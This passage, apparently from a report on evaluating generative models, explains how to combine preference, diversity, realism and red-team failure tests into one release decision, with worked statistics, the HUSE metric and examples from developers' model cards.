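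| Are its outputs varied enough? | Direct rating of sets | Counts of a named attribute, such as type of house | The wrong attribute | Sets of eight outputs from the prompts customers use |
| Can it fail in a particular serious way? | Adversarial probing | One failure that others can reproduce | The company takes a clean result as proof of safety | A few people who know the harm well, a fixed budget and a full record |
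| How often will users see a failure? | Direct rating | The failure rate on a random sample of ordinary prompts | The failure is too rare to appear | Yes-or-no labels, with 3,000 clean outputs needed to put the rate below about 0.1% |

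## Running several methods as one evaluation

A company deciding whether to replace version A with version B usually needs to answer more than one question from the decision table. It may want to know which version customers prefer, whether version B repeats itself, and whether version B can fail badly. The company must then combine the results into one decision, and how it combines them can change which version wins.

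### Totals, minimum requirements and profiles

Suppose four image models have these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Realism | Consistency | Diversity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75.0 |
| Birch | 75 | 75 | 65 | 71.7 |
| Cedar | 60 | 70 | 90 | 73.3 |
| Elm | 70 | 72 | 60 | 67.3 |

A weighted total multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. With equal weights, Aspen wins.

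With separate minimums, a model has to reach a set level on every property. If the minimums are 70 for realism, 70 for consistency and 60 for diversity, Aspen fails on diversity and Cedar fails on realism. Birch and Elm pass, and the company picks Birch because it scores higher than Elm on every property.

In a profile, the evaluator reports the scores separately and leaves the decision to whoever is choosing a model. The evaluator removes only Elm, because Birch beats it on every property. Aspen, Birch and Cedar form the Pareto front, and a game studio collecting ideas could sensibly choose Cedar.

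Small changes in the weights can change which model has the highest total. If realism and consistency share the remaining weight equally, Aspen wins when diversity counts for 33% and Cedar wins when it counts for 36%. Few companies could justify choosing one of those figures over the other. Birch never has the highest total, whatever the weights. Adding 45% of Aspen's scores to 55% of Cedar's gives 75.75, 79 and 67.5, all higher than Birch's scores, so either Aspen or Cedar will always have a higher total. A company that wants a model with no serious weakness therefore can't find it by adjusting the weights.

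Minimum scores suit properties that no other strength can make up for, such as not producing offensive pictures. Their drawback is that a small measurement error can decide whether a model passes. Elm's 60 for diversity just passes, but if the margin of error is 5 points, Elm could easily fail if the test were repeated.

Real scores conflict in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) gives Elo scores from side-by-side human comparisons. GPT-Image 1.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro Image on overall preference, 1,047 to 1,021, but lost on visual quality, 975 to 1,043. If the two scores were combined in a weighted total, GPT-Image 1.5 would score higher only if preference had more than 72% of the weight. The total would also be hard to interpret, because overall preference presumably already reflects visual quality, which would then count twice.

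### HUSE: ratings plus the model's own probabilities

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) try to derive a combined score from a definition instead of choosing weights. They start from a Turing-style test in which half of the sentences come from people and half from the model, and an ideal judge guesses the source of each. The score is twice the judge's error rate, so it runs from 0 (always right) to 1 (no better than chance).

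An ideal judge needs only two numbers for a sentence *y*: how likely people are to write it and how likely the model is to write it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{human}\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{people}}(y)}{p_{\text{people}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

and the judge answers "human" whenever this is above one half. The model can supply its own probability. Nobody knows the probability for people, so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged their answers. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences really occurred.

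The result is HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). For each sentence, software records the average rating and the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the sentence's length. A simple classifier then guesses the source from the 16 most similar other sentences, and HUSE is twice its error rate. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, the quality part. The diversity part is

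$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

so any extra separation that the model's probabilities make possible counts as a loss of diversity.

Suppose people use ten good headlines for a story equally often, and a model always writes the same one of them. Readers rate all ten as equally typical, so a classifier using only the ratings does no better than chance, and HUSE-Q is 1. But the model gives the other nine headlines a probability of zero, so a classifier that also uses the model's probabilities can identify those nine as human-written. It labels the repeated headline "machine", which is wrong only when a person wrote it, or 5% of the time overall. HUSE and HUSE-D are therefore both 0.10. A model that copies sentences from its training data has a similar problem, because it gives low probabilities to new sentences written by people.

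Hashimoto and colleagues measured the effect of lowering a language model's temperature, which makes its likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
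| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

With human ratings alone, the lower temperature would have looked better on both tasks. HUSE fell on both because lowering the temperature reduced diversity more than it improved quality.

HUSE still depends on a choice of weights, though. Rearranging the formula gives HUSE = HUSE-Q + HUSE-D − 1, which weights the two components equally. The two chat settings have similar totals but very different component scores, and someone who needs a single good reply would reasonably choose the one with the lower total. Typicality is also an odd measure of quality for creative writing, where a brilliant line may be unusual.

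A low score shows that a model's text differs from people's, but a high score doesn't prove that it matches, because a better classifier might still separate the two. The test is also fairly expensive because it needs many ratings. Hashimoto and colleagues used 20 for each of 200 sentences, or 4,000 in total. They found that 50 sentences were often enough but that most tasks needed about 20 raters per sentence.

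The biggest obstacle today is that HUSE needs the probability the model assigns to each human-written sentence, which outsiders usually can't see for commercial models. Without it, evaluators can compute only HUSE-Q, which can't detect the repeated headline. Diffusion image models don't readily give the probability of a finished picture either. In both cases, evaluators have to measure diversity from the outputs, as Albuquerque and colleagues did with sets of pictures.

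### What developers report

Large developers do combine preference tests with red teaming, but they publish much less about the second than the first.

In Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), human raters chose between pictures based on how well each matched the prompt and how appealing it looked. The new model scored 1,190 Elo points overall and its predecessor 1,093, which implies that raters would prefer the new model in about 64% of comparisons. Its lead was similar in all seven categories, from portraits to text rendering. Microsoft used these results to support its claim that the model generally does as well as comparable ones or better.

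The company's red team probed the model for eight kinds of harm. The developers used its findings to decide what to fix, and the team tested again after each round of fixes. Microsoft reports that the number of findings "decreased significantly" and that the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. It doesn't give the number of findings or attempts, describe the remaining failures, or say what level of failure would have stopped the release. The card also omits the number of votes, and it describes the model's pictures as diverse without giving any measure of diversity.

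Microsoft also doesn't say whether raters judged the model before or after the safety fixes. If they judged it before, the Elo scores may be based on pictures that customers never get. Six months later, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) described the same two kinds of test without publishing any scores.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) comes closer to a profile. The company lets people download some of its FLUX image models, and it can't withdraw those after release. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test whether its models and several competitors' models would produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Human labellers classified the results of about 3,800 prompts. The company showed each model's failure rate alongside its Elo score for general performance.

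The failure search influenced the decision to release, while the Elo scores showed that the safer models were still competitive. Black Forest Labs reports over ten times fewer vulnerabilities in its models than in other popular downloadable models. However, it published failure rates only relative to the worst model, so a reader can't tell whether a tenth of that model's rate is 5% or 0.05%. Some models also received only text prompts or only picture-editing prompts, so not every comparison used the same test. The company acknowledges that it could not directly measure what happens when someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

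Google's *Veo* describes a test of variety for its video generator, Veo 3. Evaluators generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and classified the people in them by apparent skin tone, age and gender. The videos tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race. A team separate from the developers ran this test and others on prompts the developers had not used, and an internal council reviewed the evidence before release. Google didn't publish the size of the skew towards lighter skin or how much of it the council would have accepted.

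A later comparison is closer to the choice between versions A and B. In Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), the Lite version won 54.6% of comparisons with the Fast version over 1,000 text prompts, and 47.2% over 646 prompts that included a picture. If each prompt had one decisive vote, the margins of error were about 3 and 4 points, so Lite had a real lead on text prompts, but the difference on prompts with a picture was within the margin of error. The safety result is a single sentence reporting no regression relative to the standard Veo 3.1, rather than the Fast version.

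### A plan for versions A and B

The company in this example sells pictures generated from customers' prompts, mostly everyday scenes such as houses. Its website shows one picture first and offers more on request. All results are invented. The costs assume pay of $20 an hour for ordinary raters, including fees, and $40 for people with special knowledge.

| Step, in order | People and judgments | Hours | Cost |
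|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 15 people, 300 judgments | 5 | $100 |
| Failure search | 10 people write 300 prompts for both versions, and labellers give 1,200 labels | 40 | $1,600 |
| Retest after a fix | 400 pictures from version B, 800 labels | 17 | $670 |
| Pairwise test | 66 people, 1,320 votes | 11 | $210 |
| Diversity test | 36 people, 720 comparisons of sets | 9 | $190 |
| Real-or-generated test | 60 people, 1,320 verdicts | 7 | $130 |
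| Total | | 89 | $2,900 |

The hours include three to five minutes of instructions per rater and assume that a pairwise vote takes 20 seconds, a real-or-generated verdict 10 seconds, a label 30 seconds and a probing prompt six minutes. Only the time for comparing sets, 32 seconds, comes from a study, by Albuquerque and colleagues. The total excludes the cost of generating pictures and of employees' work. Two weeks of one employee's time at $50 an hour would add $4,000, more than the cost of all the raters combined.

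In the pilot, five people try each of the three rating tasks and then spend ten minutes explaining what confused them. The company uses their answers to fix the instructions and estimate the share of ties. It doesn't use the pilot's win rate to decide whether B is better.

**Failure search.** Ten people from countries that often appear in customers' requests write 300 prompts that might produce demeaning pictures. Software sends every prompt to both versions, and two other people label each result. After any fix, the company repeats all the prompts on version B and asks for 100 new ones. Even if the retest produces no failures, the true failure rate for prompts of this kind could still be nearly 1%.

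**Pairwise test.** The company wants to detect a 55% win rate, which takes about 1,050 decisive votes, or about 1,320 votes in total if a fifth are ties. Lee advises evaluators who can't collect enough votes to report the comparison as underpowered rather than inconclusive.

**Diversity test.** The company picks 80 common prompts and names one attribute for each, such as the type of house. Raters see a set of eight pictures from each version, count how many kinds of that attribute appear in each set and compare the sets. Each prompt has three pairs of sets, and three raters judge each pair. Assuming the gap between versions has a standard deviation of 1.4 kinds across prompts, the average gap will have a margin of error of about 0.3 kinds.

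**Real-or-generated test.** Raters see a photograph beside a generated picture and try to pick the photograph. The design follows Wang and colleagues, with 100 items for each version and six verdicts per item. Their margins of error ranged from 4.5 to 6.1 points, wider than the 4.0 that 600 independent verdicts would have given, probably because people tend to agree about the same item. The company can therefore expect a margin of about 5 points for each version and 7 for the difference between two versions. Each rater also judges two pictures from an old, weak model as an attention check.

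The failure search comes before the three rating tests because fixing a failure changes the model. If the company repaired version B after the pairwise test, it would have measured customers' preference for a model it no longer planned to release. However, the search is the most expensive step, and that money is wasted if B then fails a $190 test. A company that rejects most of its candidates might run the diversity test first and repeat it after any fix.

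Each person should take part in only one task. Someone who has spent ten minutes looking for signs of fakery will probably keep looking for them in the pairwise test, and vote against a picture because of a distorted window that most customers would miss. Someone who has counted kinds of house will start the next task knowing that one version repeats itself. Recruitment sites usually let evaluators exclude people who took part in an earlier study. The three groups should still come from the same population, because otherwise differences between the test results could come from differences between the groups.

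The final tests also need prompts that the developers didn't use while improving version B. Google keeps its final test data separate for this reason. Some of the prompts should be ordinary requests that version A already handles well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes such "regression sets", which the company uses to check that a new model hasn't become worse at popular tasks.

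### Writing the decision rule first

Before collecting any final results, the company writes down what each one will decide:

- Version B's win rate must be significantly above 50%.
- B's sets may contain at most half a kind fewer than A's on average, and the whole 95% interval must stay within that limit.
- People may mistake B's pictures for photographs at most 10 percentage points less often than A's, again with the whole interval inside the limit.
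- The company must fix and retest any serious failure that others can reproduce.

If B misses any of these, A stays. One named manager can make an exception, but has to give the reason in writing.

The limits for diversity and realism require evidence that B is not much worse, because a small study could easily find no significant difference.

Without a written rule, people tend to decide what matters after they see the scores. Supporters and opponents of B could each point to the test result that favors their side, and both could sound reasonable.

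### False alarms and missed improvements

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two identical versions. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^4\approx 18.5\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here four. Using the resulting 1.25% level for each test brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 4.9%. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so the company needs more judgments to keep the same power.

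Splitting results by category quickly multiplies the number of tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two new models with an older one on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. It reports three outcomes in nine policy areas for each new model, which makes 54 comparisons. If nothing had changed, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Eight are significant, and OpenAI states that it did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The eight results form four linked pairs, because in each pair the model produced more safe pictures and so the filters had fewer to block.

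The most important outcome, an unsafe picture reaching the user, occurred on 1.64% of prompts with the old model and on 1.09% and 1.41% with the new ones, but neither drop was significant. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but these percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which 2.56% would be a single picture.

The company needs a correction for multiple tests if it plans to announce any difference it finds. It doesn't need one under its written rule, because B has to pass every test and one lucky result alone can't cause a switch. If customers have no real preference between the versions, B has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the pairwise test, so the chance of a switch is also at most 2.5%, whatever the other results.

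The danger of this rule is that it can reject a good version. Suppose B truly wins 55% of comparisons and equals A in diversity and realism. With the numbers in the plan, its chance of passing is about 90% on the pairwise test, 89% on diversity and 79% on realism. If the tests are independent, it passes all three only 63% of the time. A company that finds this too low can collect more judgments or loosen a limit, but must do so before the results arrive.

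It also shouldn't check the win rate as votes come in and stop as soon as B is ahead. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

### Version B wins on preference and loses on diversity

The failure search finds that version B draws demeaning pictures of villages in several countries. The company fixes this, and the retest finds no failures. The other tests then give these results.

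| Test | Version A | Version B | Difference, with 95% interval | Does B pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, without ties | 42% | 58% | B's win rate is between 55% and 61% | Yes |
| Kinds per set of eight | 4.0 | 2.9 | −1.1 (−1.4 to −0.8) | No |
| Mistaken for a photograph | 38% | 41% | +3 points (−4 to +10) | Yes |

The diversity result is clear. A's sets contained more kinds for 52 of the 80 prompts and B's for 18, with 10 ties. Under the rule, version A stays.

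Voters preferred B 58% of the time, but they saw only one picture from each version. The result therefore applies to a customer's first picture and is weak evidence of which version customers would prefer if they asked for more.

The company could use B for the first picture and A for the rest. If its records show that most customers stop after one picture, this would give those customers the version they prefer. Repetition would still be a problem across customers, though, because thousands of estate agents might end up with nearly the same house in their brochures.

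Changing B's settings is probably worth trying first. A lower guidance scale may restore some variety but reduce consistency somewhat. The company should treat the result as a new version and repeat the pairwise and diversity tests with new raters and prompts, for about $400. It should also rerun the prompts from the failure search, since more varied pictures may include failures that the old setting made rare.

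If no setting passes, the company can measure the trade-off directly by showing people eight pictures from each version and asking which set they would rather receive. If people vote at the same speed as in the diversity test, 1,320 votes would cost about $300. If they choose A's sets, the company has no reason to reconsider. If they choose B's despite the repetition, the limit of half a kind was probably too strict for these customers. The manager could then make a written exception for B, and the company could set a looser limit before testing the next version.
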